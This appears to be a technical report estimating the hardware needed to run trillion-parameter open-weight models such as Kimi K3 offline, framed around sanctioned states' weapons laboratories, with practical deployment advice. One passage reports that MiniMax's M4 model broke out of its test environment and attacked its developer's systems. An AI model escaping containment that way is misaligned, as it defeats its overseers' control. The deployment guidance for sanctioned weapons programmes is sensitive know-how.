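# Hardware Requirements for Running Large Open-Weight AI Models Offline in Secure or Sanctioned Settings

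## What running an open-weight model offline involves

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its trained parameters, so others can download it and run it on their own machines. Most people instead send their questions over the internet to a company's servers, and the company can log the exchange, refuse the request or close the account. Some governments have no such access, and others have it but will not let a foreign firm see what their engineers ask. With open weights, neither group depends on the developer, but both still need hardware. Downloading a model is easy, but it is harder to determine how much hardware is needed and whether that need would hold back the weapons programme of a state such as North Korea, Iran or Russia.

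A model that is available to download can still be far too large for a consumer graphics card. ITHome's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (2026) covers one example, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched in October 2026 and opened for download in November. Its 2.8 trillion parameters take up about 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits each, or about 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits, while a good consumer graphics card has a few dozen gigabytes of memory.

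### From question to answer

An engineer on an isolated network might give Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, a 300-page equipment manual and ask for a two-page summary.

The model is a set of files containing numbers called parameters, or weights. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion of them. A model card is the technical description that a developer publishes with the weights. Training sets the weights' values, and inference uses the finished model to produce output. Training is far more expensive. Training LongCat-2.0, a somewhat smaller model from the Chinese delivery company Meituan, took millions of accelerator-hours and more than 35 trillion tokens of text, according to Meituan's *LongCat-2.0*. An accelerator is a chip built for AI arithmetic, usually with its own fast memory. Anyone who downloads the trained model avoids that expense and needs machines only for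 inference.

K3 processes text as tokens, which are often words or parts of words. The manual is perhaps 200,000 tokens long and the summary about 1,300. The machine first runs the manual through the model, a phase called prefill. All of that text is available from the start, so the chips can process many tokens at once, and their arithmetic speed is the main limit. The model then writes the summary one token at a time, a phase called decode. Each token depends on the ones before it, and the processor must read parameters from memory again for each one. With only a few users, the processor spends most of its time waiting for parameters, so the limit is memory bandwidth, the rate at which it can read its memory.

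A small model shows the effect most plainly. In Hugging Face's *Muse-Glimmer-30B-NVFP4A16 (calibrated)*, a user's card for a compressed model of 29.6 billion parameters, every token requires the graphics card to read 16.85 gigabytes. The card reads about 1,633 gigabytes a second, which caps the output near 97 tokens a second however good the software is. The user measured 74.7. (A technique that drafts several tokens ahead and then checks them together can go past the cap.)

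K3 also generates more text than the engineer sees, because it reasons in text before answering. Users can choose among three levels of reasoning effort, with the highest as the default, but cannot turn reasoning off. A 1,300-token summary may therefore require decoding several thousand tokens, or many more if the question is hard.

As it processes text, the machine stores intermediate results so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. These results, called keys and values, make up the KV cache, which grows with the length of the text and the number of users. If twenty engineers each load a different manual of the same length, they can share one copy of the weights, but their caches take up twenty times the space of one.

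K3 uses a mixture-of-experts design to avoid computing with all 2.8 trillion of its parameters for every token, which would be very slow. Most of the parameters are divided into blocks called experts. For each token, the model selects 16 of 896 experts and also uses two shared experts that are always active. Only 104 billion parameters are active per token, less than 4% of the total. The design reduces arithmetic and memory traffic but not storage, because the next token may use a different 16 experts, so all 896 must stay available.

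A replica is one complete running copy of a model, and a replica of K3 fits in a single large server. NVIDIA (2026) lists eight of its GB300 accelerators as the test hardware for K3. Vietnam Investment Review's *Skymizer and MiTAC run 2.8 trillion parameter AI model on server* (2026), a company press release, describes an air-cooled alternative with eight cards and 2 terabytes of memory. The weights would take about 1.56 terabytes of that memory, and the KV cache would take part of the rest. The vendors were still validating the machine, so the press release is better evidence of the memory required than of a working product.

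Servers with chips from companies other than NVIDIA can also run these models. Huawei announced support for K3.1 Pro on its Atlas A3 and Ascend 950 systems, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). ITHome's *Day-0 支持* (2026) reported that the Chinese chipmaker Moore Threads ran the model on its MTT S5000 card within two days of the weights' release. Meituan trained LongCat-2.0 and serves it on AI chips that are not GPUs.

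A model's design can partly make up for weak hardware. MiniMax, a Shanghai company that unveiled a model called M4 on 3 December 2026, says a primary constraint on its research is the capacity of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory packaged with an accelerator. Its engineers responded by cutting the KV cache per token to a quarter of what their previous design needed and moving most of it onto ordinary solid-state drives. MiniMax reports that, at 100 tokens a second per user, M4 on Huawei's 950DT chip delivers three times the total throughput of Kimi K3.1 on NVIDIA's GB300, although the Huawei chip has half the memory and 13% of the computing power. Infobae's *La china MiniMax lanza su nueva IA* (2026) cautions that the comparison involves different models in different configurations, so it does not show that the Huawei chip is better. It does suggest that a country short of advanced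 chips could gain a good deal just by downloading a model designed for that shortage.

### The largest models available for download

The table lists the largest open-weight models at the start of December 2026 and the format in which each developer stores the weights. MXFP4 and FP4 use 4 bits for each parameter, and FP8 uses 8. Storing parameters in fewer than the usual 16 bits is called quantization, and it normally reduces accuracy somewhat. Moonshot used quantization-aware training for K3, which means it trained the model with 4-bit weights from the fine-tuning stage onward so that K3 would lose little accuracy when stored in that form.

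| Model | Developer | Total parameters | Active per token | Published format | Size at 4 bits per parameter (calculated) | Weights released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 2.8 trillion | about 104 billion | MXFP4 (experts) | 1.40 TB | 4 November 2026 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | MXFP4 | 1.40 TB | 27 July 2026 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (August version) | DeepSeek | 1.65 trillion | 49 billion | FP4 and FP8 mixed (April version) | 0.83 TB | 13 August 2026 |
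| LongCat-2.0 | Meituan | 1.6 trillion | about 48 billion | – | 0.80 TB | by December 2026 |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral | 1 trillion | 52 billion | –; quantized version available | 0.50 TB | October 2026 |
| Muse Spark Open | Meta | 816 billion | 42 billion | – | 0.41 TB | 15 October 2026 |

The calculated sizes are minimums. K3's actual weights take up 1.56 terabytes, more than calculated, because the format also stores scaling factors and some parts of the model are probably stored at more than 4 bits per weight. A model published only at 8 bits would need about twice the space shown in the table.

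K3 and K3.1 Pro need the same amount of storage because they are nearly the same model. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with much more post-training, the stage that refines a model after it has learned from most of its text. Anyone who had built a machine for K3 in July could expect to run a better model on it in November. The July date comes from Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*.

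V4-Pro's parameter count depends on the version. DeepSeek lists 1.6 trillion parameters for the original release, which NVIDIA (2026) dates to 23 April. NVIDIA's *deepseek ai deepseek v4 pro 0813* (2026) lists 1.65 trillion for the August release. LongCat-2.0 was already known by July, when The Standard's *China's MiniMax plans to launch giant 2.7 trillion parameter model* ranked it equal with V4-Pro at the top of the Chinese industry.

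Mistral, a French company, is the only European developer in the table. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the quantized version of Large 4 runs on four NVIDIA B200 or B300 chips, half as many as NVIDIA used in its test of K3. Mistral compared Large 4 with Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, but the table omits both because their parameter counts are unconfirmed.

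The figures for Muse Spark Open come from the software vendor Mixpeek. Muse Spark Open is a separate model from the one behind Meta's commercial Muse Spark service, whose weights Meta keeps closed. The open model is gated, meaning that users must obtain access on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, before downloading it. This is a weak barrier to a determined state, since anyone who has the files can pass on a copy.

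M4, with 2.74 trillion parameters (66 billion active), would rank behind only the two Kimi models in size, but MiniMax had not released the weights as of 4 December. The company hopes to publish them within a few weeks, after safety reviews, according to Mediasat's *MiniMax Unveils M4 AI Model Built for Huawei Chips, Not Nvidia* (2026). During development, M4 broke out of its test environment and attacked MiniMax's own systems. MiniMax has since reduced some of the public model's cybersecurity abilities and will offer a fuller edition only to security research institutions that meet its requirements. A published model can therefore be weaker than the developer's own version in areas a military might care about.

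### Secure settings and sanctioned settings

Organisations often use an air gap to protect networks that hold secrets. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines an air gap as an interface between two systems that have no physical connection and no automated logical connection, so people have to transfer data manually. An air gap doesn't prevent an organisation from bringing in a model such as K3, because its 1.56 terabytes fit on one ordinary solid-state drive that someone can carry in.

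Running a model offline makes it harder or impossible to use most of the software and services that usually support it. The instructions on Moonshot AI's download page, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, assume an internet connection. One command installs vLLM, a program that serves models to users, from an online library, and the next has vLLM download the weights. An isolated site has to carry in the program, everything it depends on and every later fix, and somebody has to inspect it all first. The site also cannot rent extra machines for a busy week, and the model cannot search the web. On HLE-Full, a set of very hard academic questions, Moonshot reports a score of 43.5 for K3 without tools and 56.0 with them. An isolated installation can keep local tools such as a Python interpreter, so it would probably lose only part of that difference.

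A secure setting here means one whose operator can buy hardware but must isolate it. The usual case is a defence ministry in a rich country, which can order an eight-accelerator server like any other customer. Its difficulties are money, approval procedures and staff. Isolation also means it needs more hardware, because machines on one closed network cannot serve another. A ministry with four separate networks may need four replicas of K3 even if one could handle all the work.

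In this report, a sanctioned state is one under a broad embargo on advanced technology, mainly North Korea, Iran and Russia. An operator there may be unable to buy the hardware, or may have to buy it through intermediaries at a higher price and without manufacturer support, or use older chips and consumer machines instead. China is a different case because it faces chip controls but no general embargo, and it makes its own accelerators.

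A weapons laboratory in a sanctioned state cannot buy hardware freely and has strong reasons to keep its work off the internet, so other people's experience applies to it only in part. An American agency that runs a large model on a classified network shows that a large model can run on an isolated network, but the agency uses hardware that North Korea cannot order. Hobbyists run the same model on second-hand parts that are easier to get, but few of them have to serve a whole institute.

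### When a shortage is a binding constraint

Almost every organisation that uses AI would like more hardware, so being short of it is weak evidence that hardware limits what a programme achieves. The shortage matters if it is a binding constraint, meaning that relieving it would change the outcome. The term comes from optimisation, where a constraint binds if loosening it would improve the best attainable result.

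Suppose the laboratory has one replica of K3 and its engineers queue for it, so that a summary requested in the afternoon arrives the next morning. Doubling the hardware would shorten the queue. That would speed up the weapon project if the engineers are the bottleneck and spend half their week waiting for answers. But if the project is waiting for nuclear material, or for a test stand that is free twice a year, the weapon would be ready on the same day as before.

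Hardware can limit a programme in two ways. The programme may lack the memory to run a capable model at all, in which case one more server could make a large difference. Or it may be able to run the model but produce too few tokens a day for the work it has planned. Whether a given stock of chips produces enough depends heavily on the workload. Thirty engineers asking questions place a modest load on one replica, while thousands of AI agents working around the clock on simulation code would need many replicas.

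## Calculating memory and speed from a model's design

A few numbers that developers publish with a model's weights largely determine whether a laboratory can run the model and how many tokens a day it gets. Before buying a machine, an engineer can use them to estimate the memory needed for the weights and for each user's text, the highest possible decode speed, and the time prefill takes.

Kimi K3 is the example throughout, and the results also hold for K3.1 Pro. The design figures come from K3's configuration file. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks* lists these values. A gigabyte here is a billion bytes. Much software counts in gibibytes, which are 7% larger, but labels them "GB", so figures from different sources can differ because of the units alone.

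### Memory for the weights

weight memory (bytes) = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Calculating the memory for a model's weights takes one multiplication if they are all stored at the same precision. But K3 stores its routed experts, only some of which are used for each token, at 4 bits, and attention, the shared experts and most other parts at 16 bits.

Each routed expert consists of three grids of 3,584 by 3,072 numbers, or about 33 million parameters. 92 of the model's 93 layers (all but the first) have 896 of these experts each, which makes 2,723 billion parameters. Every group of 32 weights also shares an 8-bit scale, which raises the storage per weight from 4 to 4.25 bits. The experts therefore take up 2,723 billion × 4.25 ÷ 8 bytes, or about 1,446 GB.

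The size of the rest can be calculated from the number of active parameters. Sixteen experts in each of 92 layers come to 48.6 billion parameters. Moonshot lists 104 billion as active, so about 55.4 billion must be in parts that every token uses. The vision encoder and the table that turns tokens into numbers add 1.6 billion, making 57 billion in total. At 16 bits each, they take up about 114 GB.

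The two parts add up to 1,560 GB. The cloud company Hyperstack (2026) downloaded the model and measured 1,560.94 GB. The 0.94 GB difference is smaller than the rounding in Moonshot's figure of 104 billion. A user's Hugging Face model card for a compressed K3 also lists 1,347 gibibytes, or 1,446 GB, for the routed experts.

A running server needs somewhat more memory because each chip keeps its own copy of some small parts of the model. In a user's deployment report on Moonshot AI's download page, each of sixteen NVIDIA H200 accelerators held 102.75 GB of weights, compared with 97.6 GB for an even split. That is 5% more, or 13% more if the software's figure was in gibibytes.

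### Memory for each user's text

cache per token (bytes) = layers that keep a cache × numbers stored per layer × bytes per number

In a conventional design, every layer keeps a cache. Attention, which relates each token to earlier ones, is divided into heads that work in parallel, and the layer stores a key and a value per token for each head or group of heads. Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, applies the formula to Mistral-7B, a small model with 32 layers and eight sets of keys and values per layer, where each key and each value has 128 numbers. At 2 bytes per number, each token needs 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes, or about 131 kilobytes.

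K3 has nearly 400 times as many parameters as Mistral-7B but needs only about a fifth as much cache per token. In 69 of its 93 layers, Kimi Delta Attention condenses all the earlier text into a fixed-size state, which the model overwrites at every token. Only the other 24 layers store data for each token, and each stores one compressed list of 576 numbers instead of separate keys and values for 96 heads. At 2 bytes per number, the cache takes 24 × 576 × 2, or 27,648 bytes per token.

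Figures from the H200 deployment can be used to check the formula. Its software reserved 7.95 GB on each chip and reported room for 308,608 tokens. If that figure is in gigabytes, each token takes 25.8 kilobytes, which is too low. If it is actually in gibibytes, each token takes 27.7 kilobytes, which matches the formula.

The fixed state also takes up 434 megabytes for every conversation, however short. It holds a grid of 128 by 128 numbers for each of 96 heads in 69 layers, at 4 bytes a number. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) gives about 54 megabytes on each of eight GPUs, which is the same total. (SGLang is a program that serves models to users.) Below about 16,000 tokens, a conversation's state takes up more memory than its cache.

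For the 200,000-token equipment manual, the cache takes up 5.5 GB and the state 0.4 GB. If K3 used ordinary attention, with a key and a value for each of 96 heads in all 93 layers, the cache for the same manual would take up 914 GB. Most conventional models save memory by letting groups of heads share keys and values. With eight groups, as in Mistral-7B, a model of K3's shape would still need 76 GB.

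The formula gives the size of one copy of the cache, but a server may hold several. K3's compressed cache has no separate heads to divide among chips, so in the usual arrangement every chip stores all of it. LMSYS avoided this duplication by having each chip store a different set of token positions. On eight GB300s, this raised the cache's capacity from 1.5 million tokens to 12.2 million, or from about seven such manuals to about sixty.

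### The ceiling on decode speed

highest speed for one user (tokens per second) = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

The common shortcut of multiplying active parameters by advertised precision greatly underestimates the bytes read for K3. It gives 52 GB (104 billion × 4 bits), but more than half of the active parameters are stored at 16 bits. The table gives a fuller count, using LMSYS's figures for attention and calculating the rest from the configuration.

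| Part of K3 | Parameters | Bits each | Memory | Read for each token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routed experts | 2,723 billion | 4.25 | 1,446 GB | 26 GB |
| Attention | 36 billion | 16 | 72 GB | 72 GB |
| Shared experts | 12 billion | 16 | 24 GB | 24 GB |
| Other parts that are always active | 7 billion | 16 | 14 GB | 14 GB |
| Token table and vision encoder | 1.6 billion | 16 | 3 GB | almost none |
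| Total (before rounding) | 2,780 billion | – | 1,560 GB | 137 GB |

The experts make up 93% of the stored model but only 19% of what the chips read per token for one user. The always-active parts account for the other 111 GB, so K3 reads 2.6 times as much as the shortcut suggests, and its maximum speed is 2.6 times lower. Compressing the always-active parts to 8 bits would shrink the model by less than 4% but cut the reading per token by about 40%, possibly with some loss of accuracy.

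Eight GB300 accelerators can each read about 8 terabytes a second, or about 64 terabytes a second in total. Dividing that total by the 137 GB they must read for each token gives a ceiling of about 470 tokens a second for one user. With the manual loaded, they must also read its 5.5 GB cache for each token, which lowers the ceiling by about 4%.

The calculation holds only if all eight chips read their share of the weights at the same time. An operator can instead split the model by layers, so that the chips process each token one after another. This needs less communication between chips, but only one chip reads at any moment, so the ceiling for one user falls to about 59 tokens a second. A two-processor server that keeps the whole model in ordinary memory, at perhaps 440 GB a second, has a ceiling of about 3 tokens a second.

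### The time to read a prompt

operations = 2 × active parameters × tokens in the prompt

time (seconds) = operations ÷ operations per second

The formula multiplies by 2 because each active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. K3 needs about 208 billion operations per token, so a 32,000-token prompt takes 6.7 quadrillion. The formula leaves out the work of comparing each token with all the earlier ones, which K3 does in its 24 full-cache layers. This work adds roughly 11% at 32,000 tokens, for a total of about 7.4 quadrillion operations. It grows with the square of the prompt's length, so it would add about 70% for the 200,000-token manual.

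An H200 can do just under 1 quadrillion 16-bit operations a second, so sixteen would need about half a second to process the prompt at full speed. At half that speed, which is more realistic, they would take about a second.

Memory bandwidth hardly matters here, because each expert processes about 570 of the 32,000 tokens. Sixteen H200s could read the entire model once in about 0.02 seconds.

Prefill speed is limited by arithmetic, so a machine with little fast memory can still prefill at a usable speed. In *Achieving Cloud-Grade SLOs for Local Mixture-of-Experts Inference through CPU-GPU Hybrid Design*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) kept DeepSeek-V3 in ordinary memory and streamed its weights through a consumer graphics card, which prefilled 32,000 tokens within 30 seconds. K3 has 104 billion active parameters to DeepSeek-V3's 37 billion, so it would take about 75 seconds to prefill the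 same prompt, provided the link to the card could carry its much larger weights fast enough.

### Serving many users at once

When one person uses K3, the chips read 137 GB to produce each token, and the arithmetic takes almost no time by comparison. If a second user is also waiting for a token, the chips can apply the same weights to both requests before reading the next ones, which is called batching. In a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, batching adds almost no time until the arithmetic takes as long as the reading, so eight users together can get close to eight times the output of one user from the same hardware.

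None of this speeds up generation for any single user. The operator can double a dense model's total output by serving twice as many people at once on the same machine, but doubling one person's speed requires doubling the bandwidth, usually by buying more chips, or halving the bytes read per token.

*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) estimates that single-user decode performs one or two operations per byte read. An H100, the H200's predecessor, can do about 300 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. A dense model stored at 16 bits could therefore serve roughly 300 users before arithmetic became the limit.

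Sparse models such as K3 gain much less from a small group, because different users' tokens go to different experts. The always-active weights are still shared, but each new user adds experts that the chips must read. Park, Jeun and colleagues (2026), in *SlimWise*, give a formula for how many different experts a layer uses on average in one step:

distinct experts = m × [1 − (1 − k/m)^B]

Here m is the number of experts in the layer (896 for K3), k is the number each token uses (16 for K3), and B is the number of users. The next table applies the formula to eight GB300s, leaving out the caches and states.

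| Users at once | Distinct experts per layer | Read per step | Ceiling per user (tokens/s) | Ceiling for all users (tokens/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 137 GB | 470 | 470 |
| 8 | 120 | 305 GB | 210 | 1,700 |
| 32 | 393 | 745 GB | 86 | 2,800 |
| 64 | 613 | 1,101 GB | 58 | 3,700 |
| 256 | 887 | 1,543 GB | 41 | 10,600 |

Going from one user to 64 multiplies K3's total output by about eight, while a dense model's output would rise nearly 64-fold. Each K3 user gets an eighth of the single-user speed. At 256 users, the chips are already reading almost every expert, so further users add little traffic. Total output therefore nearly triples between the last two rows, while the speed per user falls by less than a third.

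The formula assumes that every expert is equally likely to be used, which is not quite true of real models. In a smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, Park and colleagues found that 64 users touched about 75% of the expert weights, compared with the 87% the formula gives. K3's routing is also very uneven. According to the compressed version's card, the most-used expert in one layer received more than 1,000 times as many tokens as the least-used. The table is therefore probably a little pessimistic for medium-sized groups, but the overall pattern is well supported. *XShare* (2026) reports that 32 tokens together used 62% of all experts and 64 used 95%. *Opportunistic Expert Activation* (2025) finds that at moderate batch sizes, the time an expert layer takes is close to proportional to the number of distinct experts used.

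K3 has to serve a very large number of users at once to use its chips fully. Each expert receives only one token in 56, so, given the H100's ratio of arithmetic to memory bandwidth, K3 would have to generate text for more than 4,000 users at once before arithmetic, rather than bandwidth, limited the experts' speed. The fixed states for those users alone would take up about 1.9 terabytes, more than the model itself. This helps explain why Moonshot AI recommends running K3 on 64 or more accelerators, even though eight can hold it.

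A weapons laboratory with thirty engineers is at the expensive end of this range. If all thirty worked at once on eight GB300s, each could get up to about 90 tokens a second, which is plenty for reading, but the server would produce only about a quarter of the tokens it could produce for 256 users. A state that spreads its chips over several isolated sites loses output this way at each one. Software agents working in parallel also count as users, so a laboratory can fill its batch with them if it has enough useful work for them to do.

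### How close real systems come to the ceiling

The memory formulas are close to exact, because the weights and caches always have to be stored. The decode formula gives only an upper bound on speed, and real systems can be ten or more times slower. The sixteen H200s in the deployment report could in theory produce about 560 tokens a second for one user, but they produced 16.8, about 33 times fewer.

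Chen tested the bound under simpler conditions, with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, one user and a single GPU. On the L4, an inexpensive card that reads 300 GB a second, the best result was 81% of the bound. On the H100, which reads 3,350 GB a second, the same model reached 27%, so it ran only about four times as fast with eleven times the bandwidth.

Part of the reason is that a GPU runs a model as a long series of small programs, called kernels, and the computer's main processor has to start each one. The delay is about the same on any GPU, so it takes up a larger share of the time on a fast one. Chen tested this by recording the whole series once and replaying it, which avoids most of the separate starts. This made the H100 26% faster and the L4 only 3% faster. The delay explains only part of the H100's extra time, however. Its time per token fell from 14.8 to 11.8 milliseconds,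 still well above the bandwidth limit of about 3.9 milliseconds.

Splitting a model over several chips adds further delays, because the chips must stop and combine their results many times for each token. LMSYS describes single-user decoding of K3 as limited by kernel launches and waiting, since each token at first required hundreds of tiny kernels. Its engineers raised the speed from 44 to 112.5 tokens a second by merging kernels and speeding up the exchanges between chips. The faster exchanges accounted for the largest part of the gain. LMSYS ran its other K3 tests on GB300s. If this one used eight of them, the tuned system still reached only about a quarter of its ceiling.

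Counting bytes also works less well for sparse models than for dense ones. *Why Speculative Decoding Works Better Than Predicted on Sparse MoE Models* (2026) compared such estimates with measured GPU times for steps in which a model checks several drafted tokens and so reads more experts. The additional experts took less time than their size implied. The error was small for Mixtral, which has large experts, and much larger for Qwen3-235B, which has small ones. K3's experts are nearer in size to Qwen3's. When fixed delays take up most of a step, extra reading lengthens it proportionally less, so a real system can gain more from extra users or drafted tokens than the formula predicts. The H200 machine's total output rose 8.7-fold between one user and 54, slightly more than the calculated 7.3-fold. With a draft model, LMSYS reached about 423 tokens a second for one user.

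Slower hardware tends to use a larger share of its nominal bandwidth. Wang and colleagues estimate that KTransformers, an earlier system that ran most of DeepSeek-V3 on ordinary processors, used about half of its server's nominal bandwidth. A state restricted to older or cheaper chips can therefore lose much less speed for a single user than the specifications suggest.

A low speed ceiling is therefore more informative than a high one. Without drafting, a server with a ceiling of 3 tokens a second cannot give one engineer 10, however good its software. A server with a ceiling of 500 might generate 17 tokens a second or more than 100, and an operator has to run it to find out.

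## Measured deployments on data-centre accelerators

In published tests without drafting, K3 has generated from 6 to more than 100 tokens a second for a single user. The slowest machine had twice as many chips as the fastest. A machine with enough memory to load the model may still run it slowly.

### Minimum and recommended hardware

Moonshot AI recommends running K3 on a supernode, a group of accelerators joined by very fast links, with 64 or more chips. vLLM's recipe for K3 lists a much smaller minimum of eight NVIDIA GB300s, eight AMD MI355Xs, or two servers with eight H200s each. The recipe puts the memory needed at 1,680 GB, about 120 GB more than the weights take up. Eight GB300s or MI355Xs have about 2,300 GB. Eight B200s have 1,440 GB, which is too little for the weights alone, so vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) lists a minimum of sixteen for that chip.

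Moonshot's figure suits a company with many customers. In a group of eight chips, each chip holds 112 of the 896 experts in a layer, while in a group of 64 it holds only 14 and can apply each of them to tokens from many more users. The larger group also has more room for those users' caches. After loading one copy of K3, eight GB300s have about 740 GB left and 64 have about 16,900 GB, or 23 times as much for eight times the chips. In practice the chips duplicate some of the weights, so the gain is smaller. A laboratory with thirty engineers would leave most of the larger group's free memory unused.

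Models with about a trillion parameters fit on one server. Kimi K2.5, an earlier Moonshot model of that size, takes up about 595 GB at 4 bits per parameter (Lee, Lee and Alistarh, 2026, *Hardware-Native Joint Sparse-Quantization for Trillion-Scale Mixture-of-Experts*). Mistral Large 4, which is equally large, needs four B200s. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* describes tests of GLM-5, a 744-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Z.ai, at 8 bits per parameter on a single server with eight B200s. A 4-bit version would take up roughly 400 GB and should fit on four H200s.

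### Kimi K3 on sixteen H200s

A user's report on Moonshot AI's download page gives the fullest account of K3 on older hardware. The user ran SGLang on two servers with eight H200s each. The weights took up 103 GB of each chip's 141 GB of memory. Starting the model took 13 minutes, including 11 to load the weights. The files were already in the servers' file cache, so a first start would probably take longer. With short prompts, the first token arrived in about half a second or less.

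The user then measured output at six loads, with answers capped at 512 tokens and reasoning effort set to low.

| Requests at once | Total output (tokens/s) | Median time per request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.8 | 28 s |
| 4 | 30.0 | about 28 s |
| 8 | 43.9 | about 31 s |
| 16 | 76.9 | about 43 s |
| 32 | 84.4 | 57 s |
| 54 | 146.9 | 60 s |

Output was still rising at 54 requests, the largest batch the user had prepared the software for. At that rate, the two servers would produce about 12.7 million tokens a day, including the model's reasoning.

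These figures are rough. Output barely grew between 16 and 32 requests and then jumped by 74%, and one set of tests isn't enough to tell whether that was noise. The waits are also too short for every answer to have reached 512 tokens. Many answers probably ended early and left the chips partly idle while the longest ones finished, so keeping the queue full might produce more than 147 tokens a second.

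The user had first tried vLLM on the same machines, but it failed. It loaded 130 GB of weights onto each chip rather than the expected 98 GB, leaving too little memory for a useful KV cache. Spreading the model over 32 chips should have halved the weights per chip, but they fell only to 127 GB. The user concluded that vLLM was copying a large part of the model onto every chip. SGLang loaded the same files without trouble, so the files were sound. When the user instead gave each server a different set of layers, the weights took up 47 GB per chip, as expected, but vLLM crashed later in the start-up.

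vLLM's recipe had marked the H200 as verified, while SGLang's documentation marked its own H200 settings as unverified. An isolated site that trusted those labels and carried in only vLLM would have had sixteen suitable chips and no working model. It would be safer to bring in both programs.

### Why older chips run K3 slowly

The user blamed the low single-request speed on number formats. The H100 and H200 belong to NVIDIA's Hopper generation, which has no circuits for multiplying 4-bit numbers. The newer Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and GB300, has them. On Hopper, a kernel called Marlin has to convert the weights. Hyperstack's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026) explains that Marlin expands each block of 4-bit weights to 16 bits during the multiplication and then discards the expanded copy. The weights take up no extra memory, but the conversion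 takes time.

Lee and colleagues' results give some idea of how much time conversion takes. On B200s, which can run Marlin or use 4-bit arithmetic directly, their own 4-bit kernel cut the total time per request by up to a factor of four compared with Marlin. Their method also removes half of the experts' weights, so conversion alone probably accounts for less than that. The gap between the GB300s and the H200s is larger. Eight GB300s generate 111 tokens a second for one user, 6.6 times as many as the sixteen H200s, although the H200s have more memory bandwidth in total.

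Another part of the gap comes from communication between chips. NVIDIA's published recipes for running Moonshot AI's model with Dynamo, its software for coordinating inference servers, include one for 32 H200s. With four requests at once, each user got a median of 40 tokens a second, more than twice the speed in the user's report, even though these chips also lack 4-bit arithmetic. The user had split every layer across all sixteen chips, so the two servers had to exchange results over the network in every layer. NVIDIA gave each of four servers a quarter of the layers and split each layer only among the eight chips inside that server. This layout halves the theoretical ceiling, to about 280 tokens a second, but was faster in practice. The same layout had crashed for the user, so engineers have evidently fixed or avoided that fault.

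Hyperstack's own test shows how slowly K3 runs over poor links. On 32 H100s in four servers joined by ordinary Ethernet, it generated 5.8 tokens a second for one user and 14 in total for four users. Adding a fifth server would not have helped, because K3's 96 attention heads and its internal width of 7,168 both divide evenly among at most 32 chips. Hyperstack advertises the full context of a million tokens, but its server log shows a cache with room for only 140,352, too few for the 200,000-token equipment manual.

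The last cause is that Hopper lacks the specially tuned kernels it needs for K3. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX* notes that nobody has written them because vLLM's maintainers and NVIDIA have concentrated on newer chips. The speeds published so far are therefore probably well below what the hardware can do, and a state with Hopper chips and good GPU programmers could do some of this work itself.

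### Newer chips, faster links and better software

The vLLM team measured K3 at 111 tokens a second for one user on eight GB300s and 118 on sixteen. The extra eight chips added only 6%, so a laboratory with sixteen would usually do better to run two replicas of the model. LMSYS reached 112.5 tokens a second with SGLang, apparently on the same kind of chip. These similar results from two teams using different software make about 112 tokens a second the best-supported speed for K3.

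Drafting seven tokens at a time raised the speeds to 331 and 370 tokens a second. Each check yielded an average of about 4.7 tokens on coding and similarly predictable text, and 2.6 on creative writing. An engineer would therefore gain more when asking for simulation code than when asking for an unusual design.

Total output depends much more on the set-up. The cloud company Lambda ran K3 on sixteen B200s with 32 requests at once, each with 8,192 tokens of input and 2,048 of output. They generated 298 tokens a second, or about 9 per user. That is only twice the total of the sixteen H200s, although the B200s also had to process much longer prompts. Users waited an average of 9 seconds for the first token, and 1% waited 80 seconds or more.

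NVIDIA tuned its Dynamo recipes for coding agents. A typical request has 64,000 input tokens, most of them cached from earlier steps, and 400 output tokens. The H200s generated 3.5 tokens a second per chip, and the best GB300 system generated 91, or 26 times as many. Part of that difference comes from drafting, which the H200 recipe lacks, and NVIDIA simulated how many drafted tokens K3 would accept. The GB200, the GB300's predecessor, generated 20 tokens a second per chip without drafting. This is 5.7 times the H200's rate and a fairer estimate of the gain from newer hardware and its software support.

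SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Chip comparison* reports a much larger ratio, with the GB300 processing 169 times as many tokens per chip as the H200 at 107 tokens a second per user. This is misleading as a comparison of chips because the H200 result seems to come from a single test with one user. In SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Performance per dollar*, the H200's cost per token is identical at three very different speeds and always corresponds to about one request at a time, while the GB300 handles about 48 at the lowest speed.

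SemiAnalysis also counts input tokens, most of which come from the cache. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX* gives a median of 88,000 tokens of input and 413 of output for the same kind of test, so only about one counted token in 200 is newly written. The totals are still useful for comparing chips under equal conditions. SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for Kimi K3* lists these results from August 2026, at 50 tokens a second per user:

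| Chip | Arrangement | Total tokens/s per chip |
|---|---|---|
| GB300 | 72-chip rack | 8,047 |
| B300 | 8-chip servers | 6,083 |
| GB200 | 72-chip rack | 4,579 |
| B200 | 8-chip servers | 3,976 |
| MI355X | 8-chip servers | 1,622 |

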